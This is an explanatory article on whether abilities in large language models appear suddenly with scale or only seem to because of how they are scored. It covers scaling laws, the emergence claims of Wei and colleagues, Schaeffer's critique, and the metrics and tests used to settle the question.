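# Emergent Capabilities in Large Language Models: Real Thresholds or Measurement Effects, Understanding or Imitation

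## What a language model is and what is claimed for large ones

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A token is a word, part of a word, or a short run of digits. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are all built on such networks. Large models can do things that smaller ones could not, such as write working programs and prove theorems. Researchers disagree about whether these abilities appear suddenly at some size and whether they amount to understanding.

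### How a model comes to answer "563"

Given the text "348 + 215 =", a language model returns a probability for each token that could come next, and a good model puts most of the probability on "563". (This assumes that 563 is a single token, but many models split numbers up.) To write anything longer, a program picks one of the tokens, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

The model calculates these probabilities using a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that features in much of the early debate, has 175 billion of them, and this count is the model's size. The parameters start out random, so at first "563" gets about as much probability as "banana". In pre-training, the model processes a huge body of text, about 300 billion tokens for GPT-3. At each position, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that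 came next and slightly adjusts the parameters so that this token would have received a higher probability. Programmers don't enter the rules of arithmetic. According to an explainer on emergence from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, they specify how the network learns from data and find out what it can do only afterwards.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), gives the usual approximation, which is six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Each token requires about two operations per parameter in the forward pass through the network and about four more in the backward pass, when the algorithm calculates the adjustments to the parameters. For GPT-3, this gives 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or roughly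 3 × 10²³ operations.

Pre-training loss, also called cross-entropy or log-perplexity, measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so lower is better. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually followed, averaged over all tokens (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). If the next token was "563" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, that token contributes 0.11 to the average. At 0.5 it contributes 0.69, and at 0.01 it contributes 4.6.

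After pre-training, a model continues text, which isn't the same as answering questions. Given "348 + 215 = 563", it may well invent the rest of a worksheet. Developers therefore add post-training, in which they train the model on instructions paired with good responses, then on people's preferences between responses. For mathematics and code, they also use reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. In the running example, the model produces several attempts at the sum, a checker compares each with 563, and training makes the successful attempts more probable. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same parameters that hold the knowledge and skills. Raschka's summary, that pre-training supplies the knowledge and post-training gives access to it, is therefore a little too simple.

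In few-shot prompting, the user puts a few solved problems into the input, such as "122 + 301 = 423" and "540 + 219 = 759", followed by an unsolved one. The model continues the pattern without any change to its parameters. Much of the early evidence on emergent abilities comes from tests of this kind. A wrong answer in the addition test may mean that the model can't add, or that it can't pick up from two examples that addition is the task.

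### What the scaling law predicts

In its simplest form the scaling law relates loss to the number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models ranging from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion and fitted α ≈ −0.076 and c ≈ 8.8 × 10¹³. (They write the same formula with the fraction inverted and a positive exponent, and they don't count the parameters that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens.) Because α is negative but close to zero, the loss falls slowly as N grows. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95, whatever the model's initial size. Multiplying the parameters by ten reduces the loss by about 16%, and halving the loss would take about nine thousand times as many parameters.

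At 1.5 billion parameters, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to a geometric mean probability of 10% on the correct next token. Extrapolating to 175 billion parameters, well past the models in the fit, gives a loss of 1.60 and a probability of 20%. The exact values depend on how one splits text into tokens, so c has no deeper meaning, but Kaplan and colleagues found that loss fell smoothly over six orders of magnitude in N, with no thresholds.

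The formula holds only while data and training time are plentiful, and it can't hold forever, since text is never fully predictable. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind refitted the law with a separate term for the number of training tokens and a floor of about 1.69 on the loss. As van Duijn and colleagues recount, the refit showed that most large models of the time had been trained on far too little text. The recommended ratio was about 20 tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 had fewer than two. DeepMind's Gopher has 280 billion parameters and its Chinchilla only 70 billion, but Chinchilla was trained on nearly five times as many tokens, and the refitted formula gives it a lower loss, 1.94 against 1.99. Some later small models were trained on far more tokens per parameter. Meta used almost 1,900 for the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3, because a small model is cheap to run.

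The phrase "past a certain size" is imprecise. A parameter count is not very informative unless one also knows how much text the model was trained on. Training compute combines the two and is usually a better measure, but it does not account for the quality of the data or improvements in method.

Figures from November 2026 show how much those can matter, or at least that loss depends on more than the passage of time. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), proposes loss as a common measure for comparing developers and gives the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), fits two straight lines to the series. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen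 by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, seven times as fast. This neither confirms nor refutes the scaling law, because the loss is plotted against release date. Testing the law would require the same plot against training compute, which Raschka would like to see.

A smooth scaling law for loss is compatible with smooth progress in arithmetic, a sudden jump, or no progress at all. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, and three-digit sums make up a tiny part of that text. The average could improve by 5% while the probability of "563" climbs from 0.01 to 0.9 or stays the same.

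### Two claims, and why they are separate

One claim is that abilities such as writing code and proving theorems are missing from models below some scale and present above it. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gave the claim its standard form and included three-digit addition among its cases. People who build software with these models say similar things less precisely. Willison (2026), a developer who writes about AI tools, described the coding models of November 2025 as an inflection point, where incremental improvement "tips across an invisible capability line" and many harder problems become solvable. He is comparing successive products, which differ in post-training and surrounding software as well as in scale. His account also allows for gradual improvement in the underlying models that leads to a sudden increase in usefulness.

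The other claim is about whether a model understands what it writes, and it has two opposed versions. The first is that a model that writes a correct program or proof understands programming or mathematics in some meaningful sense. The second is that the model has been trained on so many examples of expert work that it can produce similar text, and that its output will stop resembling expert work when a problem differs enough from those examples.

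Whether an ability appears suddenly and whether it involves understanding are separate questions. With addition, for example, a family of models might learn carrying gradually: the smallest handles sums without carries, a larger one manages a single carry, and the largest manages them all, in numbers of any length. The scores would climb without a jump, yet the largest model would have a general procedure, which is about as strong as behavioural evidence of understanding addition can be. Alternatively, the test sums and their answers might appear in an obscure part of the training data, and only the largest model might have the capacity to retain such rare text. Its score would jump, but it still couldn't work out a sum it hadn't memorised, such as 348 + 216. Scores could also rise gradually as larger models memorise more sums, or jump when a model acquires the carrying rule all at once.

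The two questions therefore need different evidence. A plot of scores against scale helps show whether an ability appears suddenly, but it reveals very little about how the model produced its right answers. To learn that, researchers have to change the arithmetic problems or look inside the network. Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025) reach a related conclusion in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. They use the older meaning of emergence, from physics, and find that an abrupt curve is neither necessary nor sufficient for it.

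Whether an ability appears suddenly is a separate question from whether the model understands what it is doing. People confuse the two because a sudden jump in scores resembles the moment when a pupil finally understands something. They may also take evidence that the scoring method produced the jump as evidence that the ability was never there, but a model that answers 80% of sums correctly has that ability whether it improved suddenly or gradually.

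### What "emergent" means

Some of the confusion comes from the word "emergent". In the study of complex systems, a property is emergent if it belongs to the whole and is hard to foresee from the parts, as with the behaviour of an ant colony. CSET remarks that everything a neural network learns is emergent by that standard, because people design only the network's basic structure and its training algorithm. The standard therefore doesn't help to tell one ability from another. In *Key Claims in LLM Research Have a Long Tail of Footnotes*, Rogers and Luccioni (2023) found at least four narrower uses in the machine-learning literature. One of them, an ability that the model learned from its pre-training data, just describes successful training, but the other three matter.

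Some researchers call an ability emergent if the model was not explicitly trained for it. They used the word this way for GPT-3's few-shot prompting, which its developers had neither trained for nor expected. Rogers and Luccioni point out that "not explicitly trained for" can mean two things. It may mean that the developers didn't know the relevant examples were in the data, in which case "emergent" mostly describes what the developers knew. A chatbot's plausible chess moves, for example, are unsurprising given how many chess games are on the web. Or it may mean that the data contained nothing from which the model could have learned the ability. That would be remarkable, but showing it would require searching the training data for anything similar enough to help, and Rogers and Luccioni knew of no method for doing so, even where the data are public. New test questions only partly solve this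 problem, since a newly worded question can still be similar in substance to an old one.

Post-training has since made this sense of "emergent" a poor fit for the abilities that attract most attention. Developers deliberately train 2026 models to program, using reinforcement learning that rewards checkable results such as code that compiles and correct mathematical solutions.

Wei and colleagues formally define an emergent ability as one that is absent in small models and present in large ones. According to Berti and colleagues, academic papers use this definition most. It does not take training data into account and, strictly speaking, does not require the ability to appear suddenly. CSET gives the example of a professional basketball player, who has abilities they lacked at age five but developed them through years of small improvements. Rogers and Luccioni also argue that a small model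 with enough help, such as reformatted inputs, can sometimes do what supposedly takes a large one. They add that if all the models were trained on text resembling the test, the larger model will do better simply because it has more capacity to absorb that text.

**Sharp and unpredictable.** The ability goes from absent to present over a narrow range of scale, at a point nobody could have predicted from smaller models. This sense worries people who think about safety, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning. It also requires the strongest evidence of the three. Showing that a change is sharp takes many models close together in size, and Rogers and Luccioni object that the popular families leave wide gaps, for instance between 13 and 70 billion parameters. A steep but smooth rise inside such a gap would look like a jump.

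Authors switch between these senses, often within one paper. Wei and colleagues define emergence as an ability's absence in smaller models and presence in larger ones, describe it as a sharp transition, and call few-shot tasks unpredictable partly because pre-training doesn't explicitly include them. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) combines dependence on scale with suddenness and drops the condition about training. Popular accounts add other senses. CSET quotes a television voiceover about AI systems "teaching themselves skills", which is not part of the scientific definitions of emergence.

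### Who holds what

Wei and colleagues hold that the sudden jumps in performance are real and cannot be predicted by extrapolating from smaller models. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jumps come from the choice of scoring rule, and Rogers and Luccioni find their case convincing. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell, 2025) reports other researchers' view that most supposedly emergent abilities reflect a single, predictable improvement in how well larger models use the examples and instructions in a prompt.

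The best-known sceptical slogan about understanding in language models is "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that stitch together linguistic form without reference to meaning. Lin notes that the phrase began as shorthand for a broader critique, which also covered the sources of training data and the harms of synthetic text. At the other extreme, some people see the models as early minds. Lin rejects both views and credits the models with functional understanding in bounded domains, meaning that they can use information appropriately across tasks, but not with the embodied, experiential understanding that people have. Krakauer and colleagues are stricter, and regard intelligence in language models as unproven. They grant that the models have capabilities, perhaps superhuman ones, but note that a pocket calculator does too.

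## Early scaling curves and their jumps

The claim that abilities appear suddenly rests largely on graphs published between 2020 and 2022. Each plots several models' scores on a single test against their size or training compute. Newer models, some much smaller, have long since passed these scores, which are now of historical interest.

### Three-digit addition in GPT-3

Brown, Mann and colleagues introduced GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). They tested each size on 2,000 random problems per type of arithmetic, such as three-digit addition ("What is 556 plus 497?"), and counted only exactly correct answers. The largest model got 80.2% of the three-digit additions right when the prompt contained a few solved examples, and 65.5% when it contained one. The next largest, with 13 billion parameters, got 8%, and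 models below 6 billion got less than 1%.

The team also checked whether the largest model had memorised the sums. They searched the training data for the test problems, written with either a plus sign or the word "plus", and found 17 of the 2,000 additions. Many wrong answers came from failing to carry a 1, which is an error in calculation rather than recall. The search would have missed sums laid out in tables, but wholesale memorisation looks unlikely.

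*Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) uses this result as one of three examples of abilities that appear abruptly while loss falls smoothly. The second is DeepMind's Gopher on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. Gopher models with under 6 billion parameters scored below 30%, where guessing gives 25%, and the 280-billion-parameter model scored 60%. The third example is weaker because the gain was only seven percentage points, though it was faster than earlier progress. A family of Google models went from solving 6% of programming problems to 13% as size doubled from 68 to 138 billion parameters.

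Ganguli and colleagues' practical worry was that a developer can calculate a model's loss before paying to train it, but not which abilities it will have. They also describe surprises that can occur without a threshold. People can type anything into a language model, so an ability can go unnoticed until somebody asks for it. The makers of the game AI Dungeon gave GPT-3 extra training for fantasy role-play, and players found they could get it to discuss any topic. Such surprises depend on how thoroughly people test a model, not on its scaling curve.

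### The case made by Wei and colleagues

Wei and colleagues collected published results from five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each family consists of models that one developer trained at several sizes by much the same method. For each test, they plotted score against training compute on a logarithmic axis, where equal distances represent equal multiples. They counted an ability as emergent if scores stayed near chance up to some scale and then rose well above chance. Random guessing would score about zero on arithmetic problems, 25% on four-option questions and 50% on yes-or-no questions.

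One of their graphs shows results on a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. GPT-3 first scores above chance at 13 billion parameters, or about 2 × 10²² training operations, and LaMDA at 68 billion, or about 10²³. The figure for GPT-3 depends on a generous reading of "above chance", because the 13-billion-parameter model got 92% of three-digit additions wrong in OpenAI's own tests. If the standard were usually adding correctly, the threshold would be 175 billion parameters.

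On MMLU, models of roughly 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing in the GPT-3, Gopher and Chinchilla families, while the largest model in each did much better. Wei and colleagues found this striking because the questions cover so many subjects. It suggested that broad factual knowledge might need a model above a certain size, at least if the model can't look things up. Some of the thresholds they list are:

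| Ability | Family | Parameters | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, average of 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| MMLU, 30 subjects | Chinchilla | 70 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Recognising toxic comments | Gopher | 7.1 billion | 1.3 × 10²² |
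| Answering questions truthfully (TruthfulQA) | Gopher | 280 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| Word in Context | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |

The last row, Word in Context, impressed people most. In this test, the model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. One item tests the word "outfitter". In the first sentence an outfitter provides everything for a safari, and in the second someone goes to a specialist outfitter to buy boots. The correct answer is no. With 32 solved examples in the prompt, the largest GPT-3 scored 49.4%, about the same as random guessing, and rewording the question didn't help.

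Brown and colleagues had a plausible explanation for GPT-3's failure. GPT-3 processes text from left to right, so its representation of each token can draw only on earlier ones, which may make it harder to compare two passages. They suggested training a model of similar size that processes text in both directions. DeepMind's Chinchilla, another left-to-right model, also failed. But the score of Google's PaLM, also left-to-right, rose well above chance between 62 and 540 billion parameters, so more scale was enough without a change in design. Anyone extrapolating from GPT-3 would have expected larger models to keep scoring near chance. Wei and colleagues concluded that a test every current model fails is a good candidate for a future jump.

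The diagnosis may still be right, though. The GPT-3 paper also reports that BERT-Large, a far smaller model that does process text in both directions, scored 69.6% after training on examples of the task. So PaLM's result shows that a large enough left-to-right model can get above chance from a prompt, but not that the task requires a large model.

### Measuring a jump

BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that many researchers contributed, came with two measures for the shape of a scaling curve. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, use both. Let y₁, y₂, …, yₙ be the scores of n models in order of size, and let I be the highest score minus the lowest, with a minus sign if the best model is smaller than the worst. Then

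breakthroughness = I / √(median of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

linearity = I / √(mean of (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

Linearity and breakthroughness both divide the total gain by the size of a typical step from one model to the next. Breakthroughness uses the median to measure the typical step. The size of a single huge step doesn't affect the median, so a curve that gains nearly everything in one step has a small denominator and high breakthroughness. Linearity uses the mean of the squares, which a huge step raises, so the same curve has low linearity.

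Berti and colleagues give the example of four models that score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The steps are 5, 10 and 70 points, and the total gain is 85. Dividing the total gain by the median step, 10, gives a breakthroughness of 8.5. Dividing it by the root mean square of the steps, about 41, gives a linearity of about 2.1. If the same gain came in three equal steps, both measures would be 3, which is the highest linearity that four models can have.

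The formulas have weaknesses that matter for reading the early literature. Adding two smaller models to the example, with scores of 4% and 4.5%, lowers the median step to 5 and doubles breakthroughness to 17.2, although the top of the curve is unchanged. If more than half the steps are exactly zero, breakthroughness is infinite. The formulas also don't account for model size, so a step from 13 to 175 billion parameters counts the same as a step from 1.3 to 2.7 billion.

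Wei and colleagues sorted the tests by hand instead of using these measures. Two of them went through 210 BIG-Bench tasks and agreed on labels. They classed 67 tasks as emergent, 25 of them with GPT-3 or LaMDA and 42 only with PaLM. Another 58 improved smoothly, and on 45 no model beat chance. The remaining 40 were too noisy or fitted no category. The 45 tasks on which no model beat chance included program synthesis and mathematical induction, a good indication that the list is old.

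They found no clear trend in which kinds of task jumped. Tasks labelled as logical reasoning were not especially likely to jump, and arithmetic tasks were less likely than they had expected. "Modified arithmetic" is on the emergent list, while "simple arithmetic" is on the smooth one. The labels also depend on who assigns them. Berti and colleagues report that the BIG-Bench team classified a periodic table task as a breakthrough, while Wei and colleagues classified it as smooth.

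### Techniques that help only large models

Wei and colleagues also call a prompting or training technique "emergent" if it does nothing, or does harm, until the model reaches some size. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the best-known case, chain-of-thought prompting. In ordinary few-shot prompting, the solved examples contain only questions and answers. In chain-of-thought prompting, they also contain the intermediate steps, and the model then writes out its own steps before answering.

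One of their problems is about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. After ordinary examples, a model answered 27. After examples with steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. On GSM8K, a collection of such word problems, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Model | Answer only | With chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA, 8 billion | 3.2 | 1.6 |
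| LaMDA, 68 billion | 5.7 | 8.2 |
| LaMDA, 137 billion | 6.5 | 14.3 |
| PaLM, 8 billion | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| PaLM, 62 billion | 9.6 | 29.9 |
| PaLM, 540 billion | 17.9 | 56.9 |

Writing out steps made small models' answers worse, because the steps were fluent but made no sense. Larger models made fewer such mistakes. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, the 62-billion-parameter PaLM multiplied 4 by 6, while the 540-billion-parameter version converted the length to 48 inches and divided. Having the model write a row of dots before its answer gave about the same score as having it answer directly, so the content of the steps seems to matter, not just the extra computation from producing more tokens.

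A threshold of this kind is the size at which one curve crosses another. Two smooth curves can cross, so the threshold doesn't require a jump in either score. It also depends on the test. Wei, Wang and colleagues put it at around 100 billion parameters, but the table shows a large gain for PaLM at 62 billion, and on an easier collection of word problems the 8-billion-parameter PaLM gained about four points. On problems that need a single step, chain of thought did little even for the largest models.

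### The caveats in the original paper

Critics of the emergence claim have sometimes raised objections that Wei and colleagues had already acknowledged, including that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed. The 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance on 14 BIG-Bench tasks on which GPT-3 at 175 billion and LaMDA at 137 billion did not, even though it took less compute to train than either. Wei and colleagues suggest that the reason may be PaLM's training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, or the way PaLM splits numbers into separate digits. They note that nobody had tested these differences one at a time, because it would have cost too much.

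Their own list of thresholds supports the point. It puts eight-digit addition at 40 million parameters, while GPT-3 needed over three hundred times as many for three-digit addition. The difference is that researchers had trained the small model to write down its intermediate results. One group also found that training models to follow instructions helped only those with at least 68 billion parameters, but another group soon got it to work in an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture.

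For six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues measured how much probability LaMDA models assigned to the correct answer. The loss on that answer improved steadily even among models of up to 27 billion parameters, whose scores were close to chance. They conclude that small models get better at these tasks in ways the scores don't reflect.

That conclusion needs some care, because a model can assign more probability to the right answer without getting better at choosing it. On the three multiple-choice tasks, the loss on the wrong options fell too. Wei and colleagues explain that larger models give fewer probabilities very close to 0 or 1, which lowers the average loss on right and wrong options alike. Scores rose only where the gap between the two losses widened. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (Xia et al., 2022) likewise attributes gains on BIG-Bench to the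 gap between correct and incorrect options. It compares 12 tasks on which performance improves steadily with scale (high linearity) and 6 on which it improves suddenly (high breakthroughness). Performance on those 6 rose steeply once perplexity on general text fell below 8, which corresponds to a loss of about 2.1.

The last caveat is that exact match gives no partial credit. A model that gets most of a long answer right scores zero, so Wei and colleagues warn that this rule can make steady improvement look like a jump. Schaeffer's group later built its general objection on that idea. Wei and colleagues had considered the explanation incomplete because three of the tasks still jumped under every scoring rule that BIG-Bench provided, including some that reward partly correct text. Jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests such as MMLU and Word in Context, which have no long answers to get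 partly right.

### What curves like these cannot show

The graphs show that, in these model families and with these prompts, the larger models had some abilities that the smaller ones lacked. That meets the formal definition of emergence, but it doesn't show that the change was sudden.

Rogers and Luccioni's complaint about gaps between model sizes applies here. There is no GPT-3 model between 13 and 175 billion parameters, a nearly 14-fold increase in compute. The last step in compute is about 43-fold for Gopher and about 66-fold for Chinchilla. Even PaLM's step from 62 to 540 billion parameters, which produced the result on Word in Context, is almost ninefold. In three-digit addition, a straight line between GPT-3's last two points, on the kind of axis Wei and colleagues used, would pass through 44% at about 48 billion parameters. If a model of that size scored 44%, that would suggest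 a steady climb, while a score of 9% or 79% would suggest a step. OpenAI didn't train one, so the data are consistent with all three scores.

Each point is also usually a single training run. Two runs that differ only in their random seed can end with different scores, and a graph with one run per size doesn't show how large that difference is. Using the same seed for every size doesn't solve this because, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the starting weights a seed produces at one size have no meaningful relation to those it produces at another. Their experiments with many seeds suggest that this is a serious problem.

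Some of the tests were also too small to support much of a conclusion. "Logical arguments", one of the six tasks in the loss analysis, has 32 questions, so each answer is worth three percentage points. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du et al., 2024) left the figure-of-speech task out of its re-examination of BIG-Bench results because the test set was too small and the scores varied too much. BIG-Bench has some 200 tasks to choose from, so a few would probably look like breakthroughs by luck.

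The curves don't show why the larger models did better. OpenAI trained every GPT-3 model on the same number of tokens, so compute rose almost exactly in proportion to size, and no graph of those models can separate the effects of the two. Comparing model families doesn't help much. The 13-billion-parameter GPT-3 and a 29-billion-parameter LaMDA used the same training compute, 2.3 × 10²² operations, yet only GPT-3 scored clearly above zero in arithmetic. LaMDA did so at the next size up, 68 billion parameters, but that model had also trained on 292 billion tokens, compared with 132 billion for the smaller one. The improvement may have come from the extra parameters, the extra text or both.

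## Scoring the same answers in a different way

Most of the tests behind those early graphs gave a model one point for a completely correct answer and none for any other. In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue that this scoring creates many of the jumps, while the models' underlying predictions improve smoothly. They use "emergent" to mean sharp and unpredictable, and they accept that large models can do things that small ones can't. The paper won an outstanding paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

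### From a smooth loss to a sudden rise

The argument starts from the scaling law, loss = (N/c)^α. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, then

p = exp(−loss) = exp(−(N/c)^α)

As N grows, the loss falls smoothly towards 0 and p rises smoothly towards 1. Now suppose that the answer is k tokens long and the test uses exact match. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, then

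exact-match score ≈ p^k

A more lenient rule counts the wrong tokens. Their expected number is k(1 − p), which falls in a straight line as p rises. For an answer of ten tokens, the two rules give:

| Probability per token | Loss per token | Exact match | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.1% | 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.22 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 35% | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 90% | 0.1 |

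Raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 removes three of the five errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.9 to 0.99 removes less than one error and adds 55 points.

Longer answers make the effect more visible. Multiplying the loss by k has the same effect on the score as dividing the model's size by k^(1/|α|). If α were −0.5, a model would need 100 times as many parameters to score as well on a ten-token answer as on a one-token answer. Miranda told AIhub, in *Are emergent abilities of large language models a mirage?* (2024), that the rise should be sharp even for one token and sharper for longer answers. When model size is plotted on a logarithmic axis, though, the formula moves the rise to larger models without making it steeper, so more of the small models fall on the flat part of the curve.

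Multiple-choice tests need a different explanation, since the model only has to pick an option. It gets the point if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a two-option question, raising that probability from 0.2 to 0.49 leaves the score at 0, but raising it slightly further to 0.51 changes the score to 1. The Brier score changes more smoothly. It is the sum of the squared differences between the model's probability for each option and the ideal value (1 for the correct option, 0 for the others), so lower is better. For probabilities of 0.2, 0.49 and 0.51, the Brier scores are 1.28, 0.52 and 0.48.

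Predictions that improve smoothly can thus produce a sudden rise in scores. Whether this happened in GPT-3 depends on how its loss on arithmetic changed with size, and the scaling law for general text doesn't establish that. GPT-3's score on three-digit addition rose from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion. If those scores equal the probability of writing the correct answer, the total loss on an answer fell more than 11-fold, from about 2.5 to 0.22. Over the same range, Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts an 18% fall in the loss on general text. Schaeffer and colleagues use the power law only as an illustration and don't need it to hold exactly. But without it, researchers have to measure whether the loss falls smoothly on each task.

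### What a test of 100 questions can detect

A model with p = 0.5 writes the whole ten-token answer correctly about once in 1,000 attempts. A test with 100 questions can't measure a rate that low, because its lowest score above zero is 1%. The model would score zero about nine times in ten, and its developers might conclude that it had no ability at all. They would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing even one correct answer. Counting wrong tokens takes far fewer questions, since 100 answers contain 1,000 tokens and about 500 of them would be wrong.

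In *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave models more attempts at each question instead of adding more questions. They trained models of 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters and let each one answer a question repeatedly until it succeeded, up to 100,000 times. Small models that would score zero on an ordinary test had success rates of around 1 in 100,000, and the rates rose steadily with model size.

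In one task, Hu and colleagues asked models to name a film from a row of emojis, which people often cite as an emergent ability. Even the 2.4-billion-parameter model succeeded in only 0.26% of attempts. Lucky guesses could distort such a low rate, so the researchers removed films whose titles are common words, such as "It". For the same reason, their method doesn't suit multiple-choice tests, where random guessing would hide any slight ability.

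### GPT-3's arithmetic, rescored

Schaeffer's group tested the argument on the four GPT-3 models then available through OpenAI's public interface, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers after seeing two solved examples. With exact-match scoring, the usual jump appeared for answers of four or five digits.

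The researchers then rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of tokens one must add, delete or replace to correct the answer. By this measure, performance improved steadily instead of jumping. They also generated more test problems and found that every model scored above chance even under exact match. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as p^k predicts.

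These results are less conclusive than they look. The graph with the extra test problems has a logarithmic vertical axis, which Berti and colleagues say makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. They add that the paper says its formula "qualitatively" matches the data but gives no error bounds or statistical test. The two largest models also differ 26-fold in size, and such a wide gap weakens the evidence for smoothness just as wide gaps weakened the early evidence for jumps.

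Edit distance is also a questionable measure of arithmetic, because it measures how similar two strings of tokens are rather than how close two numbers are. Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* uses closeness to motivate partial credit, since 376 seems a much better answer to 100 + 278 than −9.34. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 is out by 7,000 but needs only one correction. If each digit is a token, a model that answers 1000 instead of 999 is out by one but needs four corrections.

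The same problem affects word unscrambling, a task without numbers. Exact-match scores on this task show a jump. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) scores it by edit distance instead, and those scores improved steadily at first and then levelled off. They barely distinguished easy questions from hard ones and correlated poorly with exact match. A smooth curve like this may reflect something other than the ability people care about, such as producing a string of about the right length.

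### Where the jumps appear in BIG-Bench

Schaeffer's group analysed published BIG-Bench results for model families that outsiders couldn't query. They reasoned that a real jump in a model's ability should show up under any sensible scoring rule. Measured by the breakthroughness formula, possible jumps appeared under at most five of BIG-Bench's 39 preferred scoring rules. Over 92% of the emergent abilities in Jason Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under just two rules, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy.

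The 92% is hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results came from those two rules. If most tasks used them, most jumps would appear under them whatever the cause. Berti and colleagues also criticise the breakthroughness cutoff of 100. Their four-model example leaps from 20% to 90% but reaches only 8.5, and they suggest that values between 20 and 100 might reasonably count.

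Schaeffer's group also argues that chance alone could produce some impressive curves, regardless of the cutoff. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules and about ten model families, which allows up to 88,000 combinations.

A more direct test used Google's LaMDA, whose outputs were available. The researchers took tasks on which LaMDA's multiple-choice accuracy jumped and rescored the answers with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. Berti and colleagues note that this involved only three tasks, one of which hadn't originally shown a jump.

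Wei and colleagues had already reported three tasks on which performance jumped even under scoring rules that give partial credit. Schaeffer's group partly answers this by arguing that some of these rules can themselves produce abrupt changes in score. BLEU, a common score for translations, compares runs of one, two, three and four words with a reference text and takes the geometric mean of the four results, so a single zero makes the whole score zero. A perfect three-word answer therefore scores zero, because it contains no run of four words. In simulations, BLEU also fell steeply when the error rate per token rose only slightly.

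Some jumps remain even under continuous metrics. Wei reports in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that when models transcribe English into the phonetic alphabet, the loss curve bends sharply at a certain scale. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* finds that jumps on MMLU persist under the Brier score.

### Making jumps in image models

Researchers hadn't reported sudden abilities in image models, so Schaeffer's group tried to create some by changing the scoring. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. The group then invented a harsher score, the share of images with an error below a fixed cutoff. For some cutoffs, this share jumped as the networks grew.

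They got similar results with handwriting. Networks that classified single characters improved smoothly with size, but appeared to gain the ability suddenly when the test required several characters in a row to be right. Miranda described this to AIhub as the reverse of the language-model experiment, since it went from soft scores to harsh ones. This shows that a scoring rule alone can cause a jump in scores, but not that scoring caused any particular jump in a language model, whose ability might really have jumped as well.

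### Token errors are not independent

The formula p^k assumes that an error on one token does not affect the others. Schaeffer's group concedes in a footnote that this is false, but says the approximation still qualitatively reproduces the published curves.

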